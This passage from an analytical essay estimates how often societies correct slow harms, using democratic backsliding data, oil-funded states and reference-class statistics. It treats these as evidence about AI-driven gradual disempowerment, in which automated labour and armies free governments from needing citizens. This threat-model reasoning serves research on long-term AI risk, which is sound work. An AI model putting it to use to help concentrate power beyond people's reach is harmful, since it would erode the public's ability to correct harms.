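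Sri Lanka shows why a recovery might not last, and why failing the test may not be permanent. President Mahinda Rajapaksa weakened the courts and repressed journalists during his ten years in office. He lost the 2015 election to Maithripala Sirisena, who promised to limit the president's powers. But Rajapaksa's allies still held many posts, and Sirisena's coalition was divided. In 2018, Sirisena set off a constitutional crisis by dismissing the prime minister and appointing Rajapaksa instead. Rajapaksa's brother won the presidency the next year.

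Bianchi and colleagues treat this as evidence of how much damage an authoritarian government leaves behind. But mass protests forced the brother out in 2022, and by the end of 2025 Sri Lanka had the highest democracy score in its history, according to the 2026 report. The same case would therefore count as a failure in a study that ended in 2019 but as a success in one that ended in 2025.

Bianchi and colleagues give two other reasons for expecting recoveries to be fragile. New leaders often find it convenient to keep the powers their predecessors gathered. Hakainde Hichilema, whom the previous government had jailed, won Zambia's 2021 election and introduced some reforms, but his government later stopped opposition parties from organising. The international environment has also become less helpful, because Western governments have cut their support for democracy abroad and autocracies offer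 other sources of money.

A fragile recovery can also raise V-Dem's reversal rate. Argentina accounts for five of the 98 reversals, all between 1930 and 1974. Each time its democracy failed again, it could recover again and be counted as another success. If it had recovered once in 1933 and stayed democratic, it would have contributed only one reversal. *Why it matters how we talk about the 'global' autocratisation trend*, an article on the political science blog The Loop, makes the related criticism that dividing long, recurrent patterns into separate episodes makes countries easier to compare but can lose touch with political reality.

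Counting each country once would avoid rewarding instability, but it would discard a lot of information. It might be better to follow each country for a fixed period, such as 20 years after a decline begins, and record the share of that time it spent near the level of democracy it had before the decline. Argentina's repeated coups would then lower its share.

### The case for resilience

V-Dem's researchers have a reasonable reply to much of this. They asked whether declines led to stable autocracy, and found that very often they didn't. Of the 44 reversals that began in democracies, 39 involved a temporary breakdown, and almost all of these countries became democracies again.

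Instability is also a problem for autocrats. If recoveries often fail within five years, that is bad for democracy, but a country that keeps changing direction can still correct itself. This matters for gradual disempowerment because the worst outcome there is a permanent loss of influence, which is very different from a society regaining some control every decade.

Declining democracies have also become more likely to avoid a breakdown altogether. Only one of the 35 declines that began in democracies before 1994 ended without a breakdown, compared with at least eight of the 64 since. In Brazil in 2022 and Poland in 2023, voters removed the governing party while elections still worked well enough for the opposition to win. V-Dem's brief emphasises broad opposition coalitions, independent courts and honest election authorities, and finds that legislatures can do very little once a decline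 is under way.

V-Dem has also become more cautious about whether recoveries last. Its 2026 report cites Bianchi and colleagues and uses Zambia as an example of how fragile a recovery can be. Poland's score was still below its 2015 level two years after the election. The remaining disagreement is partly about what "resilience" should mean, but an estimate of correction doesn't need to settle that, because only lasting recoveries count.

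### Declines that last more than ten years

V-Dem's brief reports that countries that recovered halted the decline, on average, within four years of its start and began to reverse it within six, or about one electoral cycle. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy that broke down during a decline of more than ten years has returned to its previous level. The brief concludes that reversal after ten years is "close to impossible".

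This is the most relevant finding for a harm that might build up over decades, but it's weaker than it sounds because the brief doesn't give the number of democracies with declines that long. If there were ten and none recovered, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the recovery rate would be 26 percent. If there were 20 and none recovered, it would be 14 percent. The declines also aren't fully independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

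Many long declines are still under way. Gradual backsliding by elected leaders has become typical only in the past few decades, and V-Dem dates the start of the current declines in India and Serbia to 2008 and 2009. Neither country has recovered, but nobody knows how their declines will end.

V-Dem's definition of reversal also limits the finding to recoveries that begin within five years of the end of a decline. Chile became a dictatorship in 1973 and a democracy again in 1990, and Ghana began to democratise in 1992 after a coup in 1981. Nord and colleagues treat both as new democratisations because the authoritarian regime had established itself by then. Both declines were quick, so these cases don't contradict the ten-year finding, but they show that a country can still become a democracy after V-Dem's five-year limit has passed.

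According to the brief, a country is unlikely to regain its old level of democracy soon after a long decline. This could be because long declines do more damage or because the hardest cases last longest. Someone who loses their freedom at 30 and regains it at 50 has waited a long time, but a forecast of permanent disempowerment would be wrong to treat every case without a quick recovery as irreversible.

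Bolivia returned to democracy after a long decline, but it is not yet a clear example of a full recovery. Its decline began under Evo Morales in 2006, and its democracy broke down when the authorities annulled the 2019 election. It became an electoral democracy again in 2021, but in the working paper's data, which end in 2022, it had recovered only partly. In 2025 an opposition candidate won the presidency after nearly 20 years in which Morales's party had mostly held power.

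Hungary is now a more important test. V-Dem dates Hungary's decline from 2009, just before Viktor Orbán took office, and has classed the country as an autocracy since 2018. Its score on V-Dem's broader Liberal Democracy Index had fallen by 0.45, the largest loss on the 2026 list of declines that followed a stable period. In April 2026, Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 55.3 percent of the vote and 141 of 199 seats, enough to change the constitution, according to *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a summary by the campaign group D-Hub.

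Hungarians voted out their government 16 years after it took power, which is more than the ten-year finding might lead one to expect, but they haven't yet restored their democracy. Carothers (2026), in *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?*, finds energetic progress despite some stumbles. Scheppele (2026), in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?*, considers undoing the damage harder than winning the election. D-Hub reports that Tisza has moved quickly, and sometimes controversially, to reshape the presidency, courts and media. If Tisza has enough power to remove Orbán's changes, it may also be able to repeat some of them.

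Hungary is already in the sample as one of the 28 democracies whose declines were still under way at the end of 2025, so its result should count alongside the other 27, not be added separately as a famous success. If its recovery takes the average 3.7 years and then has to last another five, V-Dem's data won't show whether it succeeded until about 2035.

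## Oil-funded states that depend less on their citizens

Hungary's government spent 16 years weakening the institutions that could check it, but it still needed Hungarians to work, pay taxes and staff its offices. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such needs are part of why governments extended schooling and political rights, since they wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers. The history of states that already needed their citizens less would help us forecast what happens if AI removes those needs. The closest examples are probably states funded mainly by oil.

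Oil states make a useful reference class because their governments get money without having to ask citizens for it, as in the argument about AI-driven disempowerment. They don't otherwise look much like a society full of AI, but they test the causal step that the argument depends on, which cases such as pesticides and fish stocks can't do. The class is only worth using if oil money really does make governments less answerable to people, and political scientists have disagreed about that for more than two decades.

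### How oil money might protect a government

Economists use "rent" to mean income from owning something scarce, beyond what it costs to produce. A rentier state gets much of its revenue from rents that foreigners pay, and only a small part of its population helps to earn them. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) lists seven governments in the Middle East and North Africa, including those of Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Libya, that have at times got more than half their revenue from oil. Other income can have the same effect. Egypt, for example, charges ships to use the Suez Canal, and Jordan has relied on foreign aid.

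Ross draws on case studies for several ways in which this money could keep an autocrat in power:

- The government can keep taxes low, so people have less reason to demand a say in how it spends them.
- It can spend more on jobs, services and favours, which reduces discontent.
- It can stop independent business groups and associations from forming.
- It can pay for a stronger army and police.
- The country can get richer without the education and skilled work that usually help people to organise.

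The point about taxes matters most for AI. It comes from early modern England and France, where rulers who wanted more tax faced demands for representation. Jordan provides some evidence for it, since a fall in foreign aid and remittances led to more pressure for representation there in the 1980s. But Ross also quotes John Waterbury, a Middle East specialist who found little evidence that taxation in the region had ever made people demand democracy. Heavy taxes set off revolts, especially in the countryside, but these didn't turn into pressure for elections.

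### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI. Drago and Laine think powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money through taxes and profits, and because people can threaten those organisations' power by voting or revolting. Once AI can do most jobs better and more cheaply, people no longer bring in much money. A state could then live on taxes from AI companies, roughly as Saudi Arabia lives on oil, and would gain little by paying for schools. The AI companies would collect rent from every business that used their systems instead of workers.

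Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. If rich countries came to rely on AI companies for revenue to that extent, Drago and Laine would see it as a sign that the curse was taking hold.

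Some writers expect AI to reduce states' dependence on their citizens more than oil has. Oil eventually runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and its army. AI could keep improving and take over those jobs.

An oil field stays valuable for decades, but an AI company has to keep spending to stay ahead of its competitors, and competition might leave little profit to tax. This weakens the comparison with oil rents, but it doesn't restore people's bargaining power, because whether a government needs workers depends mainly on whether machines can replace them, not on how much the makers of the machines earn.

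Oil states also differ a lot in how they treat their citizens. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had resource rents of a little over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and the same autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to nine in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt.

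Omanis became much healthier without gaining control of their government, so a forecaster shouldn't count Oman's welfare state as a correction. Drago and Laine also doubt that an AI-funded autocrat would have to make the same concessions, because surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could make a revolt hopeless. A ruler who no longer fears revolt can also take back concessions already made.

### Choosing the cases by oil income

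*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) counts a country as an oil producer in any year when its oil and gas output is worth at least $100 per person, in 2007 dollars. Mexico was the first to pass that level, in 1918. Four countries were above it in 1949, and 49 were by 2006.

This works well as an inclusion rule because it doesn't depend on what happened to a country's politics, so Norway and Saudi Arabia would enter on the same terms. A researcher could follow every country that ever passed the level, starting from the year it did, and keep it in the sample even if prices later fell.

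The share of government revenue that comes from oil is closer to the mechanism, but it partly depends on how well the country is governed. Suppose two governments each receive $1,000 of oil money per person. One collects another $4,000 in taxes, so oil makes up 20 percent of its revenue. The other collects only $250, perhaps because its officials are corrupt, so oil makes up 80 percent. A class of countries with a high oil share would include only the second, so it would tend to select states that already had weak institutions.

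Oil income per person avoids most of this problem. But Andersen and Ross point out that rich democracies invest more in extracting oil and minerals, so politics still has some influence on which countries pass the threshold. A hundred dollars per person is also too little to free a rich country's government from needing taxpayers, so Andersen and Ross report results for a $500 threshold too.

The starting date is harder to set because, until the late 1960s, a few large Western companies captured most of the rents from oil outside the West. Governments then renegotiated their contracts or seized the companies' assets, mostly in the 1970s. By one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. A country that passed $100 per person in 1950 was therefore not yet receiving most of the money from its oil.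 For a class chosen by mechanism, the starting date should arguably be when the government took control of the revenue, as long as the researcher gets that date from contracts and not from the democracy scores. The takeovers often lasted five or ten years, which Andersen and Ross found too drawn out to date separately for each country, so they tested for a change in all countries at once, around 1980.

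### What the studies found

Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 on a democracy rating from 0 to 10. He controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership, and each country's own rating five years earlier. A country that relied on fuel exports as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 lost about 1.5 points. Mineral exports had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports didn't. This fits the rentier argument, because farming employs far more people and its income mostly goes to private growers.

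Ross's evidence on why oil has this effect is weaker. If low taxes were the whole explanation, the estimated effect of oil should have disappeared once he controlled for taxes, but it fell by only 17 percent. Controlling for government spending reduced it by 7 percent, and controlling for military spending reduced it by 6 percent. The link between taxes and democracy also faded within two or three years. Ross acknowledges that these tests are crude, but they leave most of oil's effect unexplained, and the tax argument is the one that matters most for AI.

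Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that countries differ in lasting ways that researchers can't easily measure, and that these differences might explain both reliance on oil and lack of democracy. They assembled data going back to 1800 and compared countries with their own past. Among 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals, higher resource income went with less democracy in eight and more democracy in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26. Across 163 countries, they also found no general tendency for oil to sustain autocracy. If anything, the estimated effect on democracy was slightly positive.

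Andersen and Ross split the same data by period. The yearly figures below are theirs. The 20-year figures show what those rates would add up to if they stayed constant.

| Oil income per person | Period | Yearly chance of becoming a democracy, without oil | With oil | Chance over 20 years, without oil | With oil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over $100 | 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 29% | 30% |
| Over $100 | 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 53% | 27% |
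| Over $500 | 1940–1980 | 1.66% | 1.90% | 28% | 32% |
| Over $500 | 1981–2002 | 3.51% | 0.74% | 51% | 14% |

With a $100 threshold for counting a country as an oil producer, the rate of democratisation among producers hardly changed after 1980, while the rate among other countries more than doubled. Oil therefore seems to have kept producers from joining a worldwide wave of democratisation. Countries above $500 did become less likely to democratise than before, but the earlier figure for them can't be very reliable, because only 11 countries were above that level in 1970.

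### Why the same countries gave different answers

Part of the disagreement is about which years to study. No country produced any oil between 1800 and 1860, and very few produced much before the 1940s, so most of Haber and Menaldo's data comes from years when oil could not have had much effect. From 1800 to 2002, oil producers democratised at a slightly higher rate than other countries, 1.58 percent a year against 1.23 percent. The comparison is misleading because nearly all the oil-producing years fall in the twentieth century, when transitions to democracy were more common everywhere.

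Andersen and Ross also disagree with Haber and Menaldo about what to compare an oil state with. Suppose an oil state's democracy score rises from 20 to 30 out of 100, while scores in similar countries without oil rise from 30 to 60. The oil state has become more democratic but fallen much further behind. Andersen and Ross argue that Haber and Menaldo's country-by-country results don't capture this, because they cover only countries that had the resource. This seems right, but it applies to only about half of the paper. The analysis of 163 countries did include countries without oil, and its problem is mainly the period it covers.

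The 1.56 percent in the table is enough for a forecaster who only wants to know how often oil-funded autocracies become democracies. Using oil states as a guide to AI also requires comparing them with other autocracies. If both groups had democratised equally often, there would be little reason to think that a government's independence from its taxpayers makes much difference.

The hardest disagreement is over how to handle fixed differences between countries. Haber and Menaldo used country fixed effects, which give each country its own baseline and measure only departures from it. This removes the influence of anything constant about Kuwait, such as its location or colonial history. But Kuwait has been both oil-rich and autocratic for almost as long as it has been independent, so the method also discards most of the evidence Kuwait provides about oil's effect. Leaving out fixed effects creates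 the opposite risk, of attributing to oil the effects of everything else that is unusual about Kuwait. Ross reported in a 2001 footnote that oil's effect was no longer statistically significant once he included fixed effects.

Andersen and Ross kept the fixed effects but let the effect of oil differ before and after a chosen year. The antidemocratic effect then reappeared in the later period, and it remained when they varied the break year between 1982 and 1990. This is their best reply to Haber and Menaldo, but I hesitate to call the effect a general law.

 

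Fixed effects can't remove differences that change over time. Democracy spread after 1980 partly because the Cold War ended, which mattered more in Eastern Europe than around the Persian Gulf, possibly for reasons unrelated to oil revenue. The model partly addresses this by allowing for the spread of democracy within each region, but Andersen and Ross acknowledge that they can't prove government control of oil money caused the change. In Ross's original study, treating the seven states of the Arabian Peninsula as a special case cut the estimated effect of oil by about 60 percent, although it remained significant. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, an article in a Columbia University journal, cites Thad Dunning's finding that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to democratise than those without it, and describes this as closer to a blessing than a curse.

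The size of the effect is uncertain too. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by about one point out of 100 over five years if the break is placed in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is placed in 1984. Andersen and Ross think these figures are too low because the average includes democracies, which oil doesn't seem to harm. Even so, they estimate that oil explains only about 4.5 percent of the variation in scores within the autocracies it affects.

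Later reviews haven't settled the argument. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable. Smith and Waldner's more recent reassessment, *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, puts the literature at many hundreds of books and articles. But there are only a few dozen oil states, so these studies largely reuse the same countries and decades and provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

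### Countries that were democracies before the oil

Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the curse. Its sovereign wealth fund, which invests the oil money, holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine quote Steinar Holden, an economist who advised the Norwegian finance ministry and who doubts that other countries can easily copy this. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption, working courts and an active press. Iran, by contrast, lacked democracy before it discovered oil as well as afterwards, according to a post on the Gulf Research Blog.

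There is also evidence beyond Norway that the starting point matters. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic avoided the damage. Andersen and Ross cite research finding that oil keeps autocracies from becoming democratic but has no average effect on democracies.

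The 11 countries that Andersen and Ross class as oil producers in 1960 show the same split. Canada, the United States, Trinidad and Venezuela had elected governments around then, and all but Venezuela have remained democracies. None of the other seven (Bahrain, Gabon, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia) has become an established democracy, although Iraq has held competitive elections since a foreign invasion removed its dictator. If we count this as zero transitions out of seven, the 95 percent upper limit on the transition rate is 35 percent. The real uncertainty is greater, because six of the seven are neighbours on the Persian Gulf and so are not independent cases.

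Many of the countries adopting AI fastest are democracies, so their starting point is more like Norway's than Kuwait's. This is probably the best argument for optimism in the oil record. The transition rates in the table measure how often autocracies become democratic, so a forecaster shouldn't use them directly to estimate whether a democracy will last.

But Norway's government never stopped depending on its citizens. About 70 percent of its revenue comes from sources other than oil, and in 1995 fuel exports were worth 13 percent of Norway's economy, compared with 46 percent of Kuwait's. Norwegians could still strike or refuse to pay taxes. Their democracy may have survived because its institutions were strong or because the government still depended on its citizens, and this one case can't show which explanation is right.

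Botswana is a somewhat harder test. Its mineral exports were worth 35 percent of its economy in the mid-1990s, the highest share on Ross's list, and it has held regular elections since independence in 1966. The same party won every election until 2024, so for 58 years it was unclear whether voters could remove the government. Venezuela's democracy lasted about four decades on oil money before it eroded, so early success is not reliable evidence that a democracy will last.

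### What oil states still need from people

Even the richest oil state needs people to pump the oil, run the ministries and serve as soldiers. Ross found that oil exporters spent more on their armed forces but didn't have a larger share of their workers serving in them. Their soldiers can still refuse an order or overthrow the ruler.

The shah of Iran had spent much of the country's oil wealth on the military, but in 1978 striking oil workers cut off his revenue, and the army eventually stopped defending him. The revolution didn't produce a democracy, so it wouldn't count as a correction, but it shows that a government with plenty of oil can still fall when its workers and soldiers stop cooperating. A government with automated oil fields and an automated army would be much less vulnerable to this.

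Oil states also depend on other countries. They sell to countries whose populations work and consume, and a fall in the oil price can force a government to ask its citizens for money again, much as the loss of foreign aid did in Jordan. Foreign governments can lend, impose sanctions or support an opposition. If AI made most states less dependent on their people at the same time, these outside pressures would probably weaken.

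For these reasons, oil-funded autocracies may become democratic more often than equally autocratic states that could run on AI. Oil-funded autocracies are a fairer comparison for an earlier stage, when AI companies provide much of a government's revenue but people still staff its army and offices.

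## Whether to separate harms that weaken the institutions that correct them

Democratic backsliding can disable the courts that might stop it, while overfishing leaves the fisheries agency able to try again. If societies rebuild fish stocks much more often than they restore courts, the average correction rate for all slow harms will be a poor forecast for either.

Conditioning the base rate would mean counting only harms that, as they continue, weaken the institutions that could correct them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-driven disempowerment to do this, so the decision to condition could change the forecast more than any choice of threshold or deadline. Researchers could also use that decision, like those other choices, to get the answer they wanted.

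### What conditioning does to a forecast

In this invented example, a researcher has followed 100 slow harms to their end:

| Effect on correcting institutions | Harms | Corrected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them intact | 70 | 56 | 80% |
| Weakens them | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| All harms | 100 | 62 | 62% |

The pooled rate of 62 percent doesn't describe either group. If q is the probability that AI-driven disempowerment belongs with the harms that weaken institutions, the forecast is:

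0.8(1 − q) + 0.2q

The forecast chance of correction is 26 percent at q = 0.9 and 50 percent at q = 0.5. It falls by six percentage points for each 0.1 increase in q.

The formula gives 62 percent only when q is 0.3, the share of institution-weakening harms in the sample. Someone who uses the pooled rate therefore implicitly assumes that AI is no more likely to weaken institutions than a slow harm picked at random from the sample. That could be true, but the make-up of a historical sample is not a good reason to believe it.

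### Narrow classes and reliable ones

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the best-known advice on choosing a reference class in 1949. He recommended the narrowest class that still allows reliable statistics, as Buchholz (2023) explains in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*. Harms that weaken the institutions that correct them are a narrower class than slow harms in general. If 30 cases are enough for reliable statistics, his advice favours the 20 percent rate for any harm known to be of this kind.

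Buchholz describes a court case that shows how hard this advice can be to follow. In 1991, Charles Shonubi was caught at a New York airport with 427.7 grams of heroin. He had made at least seven earlier smuggling trips, and his sentence depended on the total amount he had carried. The first estimate multiplied 427.7 by eight, which treats Shonubi as a class of one, and the resulting judgment did not stand. Analysts then used data on 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport over the same period. But Shonubi also belonged to other classes, including all smugglers at that airport, Nigerian smugglers at any airport, and toll collectors at the George Washington Bridge, where he worked. Using either of the other smuggler classes would have given a different answer.

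Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, objects to Reichenbach that it's often impossible to say which of two classes is narrower. Men over 80 kilograms and men with dark hair are both narrower classes than men, but neither contains the other. AI-driven disempowerment has the same problem, because it belongs both to harms that weaken institutions and to harms from new technology, and there may be very few past cases of both. *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* argues that we can often draw a reasonable conclusion in this situation, though many philosophers think we can infer nothing. Still, the correction rates for the two classes don't by themselves determine the rate for harms in both, which would depend heavily on how the two features interact.

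Hájek also argues that "reliable" is vague, and that a large sample isn't enough to make it precise. Buchholz partly disagrees. He thinks sample size is an important part of reliability, and that when the aim is prediction, information is reliable to the extent that it leads to accurate predictions. Researchers could apply this test to slow harms by calculating correction rates from harms that began before 1950, with and without the split, and checking which rates better predicted what happened to later harms.

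Another philosopher, Wesley Salmon, proposed dividing a class only by features that change the probability of the outcome. Institutional damage qualifies in the invented example, since the correction rate is 62 percent overall and 20 percent among harms that damage institutions. In a small sample, however, irrelevant features can seem to matter too. A researcher who tests 20 irrelevant features at the usual 5 percent level should expect about one to look significant. Splitting by institutional damage therefore needs some support from outside the sample.

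### Evidence that institutions affect correction

Such support exists, though it isn't very direct. V-Dem emphasises independent courts and also reports that fair and independently run elections played a role in almost half of the reversals between 2000 and 2023. The oil studies also fit, since oil-funded autocracies have become democracies less often than other autocracies since 1980, though researchers dispute the cause.

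In *Unity makes strength*, Panzano and Tomini (2026) compared 69 declines that began in democracies between 2000 and 2023. They recorded acts of resistance by courts and officials, opposition parties, protesters and foreign governments, then looked for combinations associated with democratic survival. The two most robust combinations both included peaceful protest and resistance from courts or officials, with opposition parties added in one and foreign pressure in the other. Courts or parties acting alone sometimes succeeded too, but this depended more on the country. Democracy sometimes survived even without such resistance.

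*Autocratic Counterfactuals* (Van Lit, 2026) gives less support for conditioning on institutions. Van Lit took 50 declines led by elected governments and looked for countries that did not decline but closely resembled the declining ones in every institutional respect but one. In 21 such comparisons, no single formal institution clearly prevented a decline from starting, but lower ideological polarisation did.

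That result concerns whether a decline starts, whereas conditioning depends on whether institutions help to end one. Both studies could also be right if a country can survive losing any one institution but not several at once. Still, the result is a reason not to classify harms by what happens to the courts alone. A harm that captures one regulator while the press, courts and opposition keep working probably has more in common with overfishing than with the takeover of a whole state.

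### Whether conditioning assumes the answer

An optimist could object that putting AI in the group with a 20 percent correction rate assumes that AI will weaken courts, elections and the press. People disagree about gradual disempowerment largely because they disagree about whether this will happen.

But people can state this dispute openly as a disagreement about the value of q. Someone who thinks, as Davidson does, that people could use AI to help them respond might set q at 0.2, which gives a forecast of 68 percent. A pessimist who sets it at 0.9 gets 26 percent. They can then argue about what AI is likely to do to institutions, which they can investigate.

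I think this reply mostly works, but q is easy to misuse. It has to be the probability that AI weakens the institutions that correct harms, not the probability that people end up powerless. If someone chooses q by imagining a story that ends badly, q already includes the failure to correct the harm, and applying the 20 percent rate counts that failure twice.

The formula also assumes AI is typical of whichever group it belongs to. Oil states still need soldiers and officials, but a state that ran on AI might not, so its harms could be harder to correct than any of the 30 in the example. But AI might also make courts and journalists much better at their jobs, which could raise the chance of correction above 80 percent. Reasonable forecasts can therefore fall outside the range from 20 to 80 percent.

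### Smaller samples

Splitting the sample leaves fewer cases in each group, which can make the estimates less precise. In the invented example, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 52 to 71 percent for the pooled rate and from about 10 to 37 percent for the 30 harms that weaken institutions.

The pooled rate is 42 percentage points too high for harms that weaken the institutions that correct them. An estimate from only the 30 cases of such harms would typically be off by about 7 points, and one from five cases by about 18, so a separate estimate would typically be more accurate even with few cases.

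If the true rates were 55 percent for harms that weaken institutions and 65 percent for the rest, the pooled rate would still be 62 percent, only 7 points too high for the first group. Allowing for chance, the pooled estimate would typically be off by 8 to 9 points for that group. The separate estimate from 30 cases would typically be off by 9 points, so splitting would gain nothing.

Statisticians often compromise with a weighted average of the group's own rate and the pooled rate, giving the pooled rate more weight when the group is small. This approach seems sensible here because nobody is likely to find hundreds of well-documented harms that weakened institutions.

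### Coding with hindsight

Researchers who know that a society never corrected a harm can nearly always find signs that its institutions were failing. They are less likely to look for such signs when the society did correct the harm.

This habit could produce the whole table of 100 harms even if institutional damage made no difference to correction. Societies corrected 62 of those harms and failed to correct 38. Suppose coders who knew the outcomes labelled 24 of the failures but only six of the successes as harms that weakened institutions. The 30 labelled harms would have a correction rate of 20 percent and the other 70 a rate of 80 percent, as in the table. A reader who saw only the results couldn't tell that the difference came from the coding.

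### Damage that the harm itself caused

Coders who don't know the outcome can also misclassify harms if they go by how much institutions weakened while each harm lasted. The harm itself causes some of that weakening, and a harm that people correct quickly has little time to cause any.

Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) warn in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment* that researchers often distort their estimates in experiments by controlling for something the treatment could have changed, or by dividing the data according to it. Blackwell and colleagues make the same point about comparing subgroups. Damage to institutions can follow from the start of a slow harm in a similar way, though the harm isn't an experimental treatment.

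Suppose 100 harms start with the same chance of being corrected, and each damages the courts if it lasts longer than five years. Societies correct 50 of them within five years and another ten later. A researcher who sorts the harms by whether they damaged the courts will find a correction rate of 100 percent for those that didn't and 20 percent for those that did. But each harm began with a 60 percent chance of correction, so applying the 20 percent rate to a new harm of this kind because it tends to damage courts would be far too pessimistic.

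The 20 percent figure is right for someone forecasting in year five, when the harm is continuing and the courts are about to be weakened. The forecaster can use damage that has already happened as evidence, as long as they compare harms of the same age. AI-driven disempowerment is at most in its early stages, so we need the correction rate measured from the start of each harm.

### Coding the mechanism from the start

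The best remedy is to code each harm's likely effect on institutions, using only evidence available when the harm began. For example, coders could ask whether the harm, if it continued, would reduce the money, information, independence or legal powers of the people who could stop it. They would answer from a file of laws, budgets, company records and news reports dated no later than the start of the harm.

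Somebody else should prepare the files and remove names and other clues to the outcome. Two coders would then judge each case separately, and the researcher would report how often they agreed. Removing the clues won't hide famous cases, as any political scientist would recognise Hungary from a description of its politics in 2009. To help with this, the researcher could ask the coders which cases they recognised and report the rates without those.

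Some harms would be easy to classify. Overfishing doesn't take away an agency's legal power to set limits, so it would usually count as leaving institutions intact. Oil money that frees a government from relying on its taxpayers would count as weakening institutions from when the government took control of the revenue.

Leaded petrol is much harder to code. A coder with documents up to 1923 would see a rich industry and a health service without data of its own, but would not know that the industry would go on to pay for all the research on the additive for 40 years. Two sensible coders could easily disagree about whether the harm was likely to weaken science.

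Honest mistakes of this kind make the groups look more alike than they are. If coders put one harm in five from each group in the wrong place, the rates in the invented example would appear to be 42 and 74 percent instead of 20 and 80. Hindsight usually makes the groups look more different, so publishing the blind coding next to coding by people who knew the outcomes would be informative.

It's harder still to judge in advance how strong an institution is. Van Lit compares a democracy that has never faced a threat to a driver who doesn't wear a seatbelt but has never had an accident. A court may likewise look independent because no determined government has ever tried to defy it. This is a good reason to base the split on what the harm does, which coders can often work out from documents, rather than on how strong the institutions seemed.

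### Why long harms might rarely end

If a harm weakens the institutions that could correct it, correction should become less likely the longer it lasts. V-Dem's finding that democracies almost never return to their old level of democracy after more than ten years of decline seems to fit. V-Dem interprets this as entrenchment, meaning that after ten years the decline tends to consolidate autocratic rule. But the hardest cases also last the longest, so countries still in decline after ten years may have had poor prospects from the beginning.

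Economists face the same problem with unemployment. People who have been out of work longer are less likely to find a job in any given month. *Estimating Duration Dependence in Job Search* (2025) gives two reasons that operate together. People with better prospects leave unemployment first, and long unemployment itself affects the search for work.

Vaupel and Yashin (1985) showed in *Heterogeneity's Ruses* that selection alone can produce a falling rate. They mixed two groups of, for example, released prisoners who might reoffend. One group, which included 80 percent of people at the start, had a constant rate of 6 percent, and the other had a constant rate of 1 percent. The overall rate began at 5 percent and fell towards 1 percent, although no individual's risk changed.

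The next table uses 100 invented harms. Its first four columns show what a researcher would observe, and the last shows how selection could explain those observations.

| Years since the start | Still running | Corrected in this period | Rate | Harms still running, if selection explains the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 100 | 40 | 40% | 80 correctable, 20 impossible |
| 5–10 | 60 | 20 | 33% | 40 correctable, 20 impossible |
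| 10–15 | 40 | 10 | 25% | 20 correctable, 20 impossible |
| 15–20 | 30 | 5 | 17% | 10 correctable, 20 impossible |

Under selection, 80 of the 100 harms are correctable, and societies correct half of those remaining in each period. They never correct the other 20. Under entrenchment, all 100 harms are alike, but each one's chance of correction falls from 40 percent in the first period to 17 percent in the fourth. Both explanations give the same numbers in every row, so more data on when harms began and ended wouldn't show which was right.

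If we know only that a harm has lasted ten years, its chance of correction in the next five is 25 percent under either explanation. But the explanation matters a great deal for deciding what to do. Every year of delay lowers the chance of success if harms entrench themselves, whereas if the fall is due to selection, delay prolongs the damage but doesn't make a correctable harm harder to correct. V-Dem's advice to act within one electoral cycle makes most sense if entrenchment is a large part of the explanation.

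The distinction between entrenchment and hard cases also matters for conditioning. Entrenchment would be fairly direct evidence that harms weaken the institutions that could end them. But hard cases could be hard for other reasons, such as poverty or civil war, and then we could learn little about AI from a low recovery rate after ten years.

### Data that could separate the explanations

Following the same case over time would probably help most. Cederlöf and Roman (2025), in *Duration Dependence and Job Search over the Spell*, did this with 2.4 million monthly reports from unemployed people in Sweden. Among everyone still unemployed, the chance of getting an interview fell by about 6 percent a month. When they compared each person only with themselves earlier on, it fell by less than 1 percent a month. They attribute about 86 percent of the overall decline to selection and 14 percent to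 unemployment itself.

A similar study of backsliding could follow each country and record how often the government obeyed rulings against it, or how well the opposition did in local elections. A steady worsening of these measures within countries would support entrenchment. If they were poor from the first year in the countries with long declines and stayed level, selection would be the better explanation.

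Repeated episodes can help too. In *Decomposing Duration Dependence in a Stopping Time Model*, Alvarez, Borovičková and Shimer (2016) used records of more than 750,000 Austrians who had been out of work at least twice. If the same people take a long time to find work both times, lasting differences between people are probably part of the reason. They estimated that changes in who was still out of work reduced the rate of finding a job by about 74 percent over the first two years, and they attributed about twice as much of the decline to these changes as a more standard method would have.

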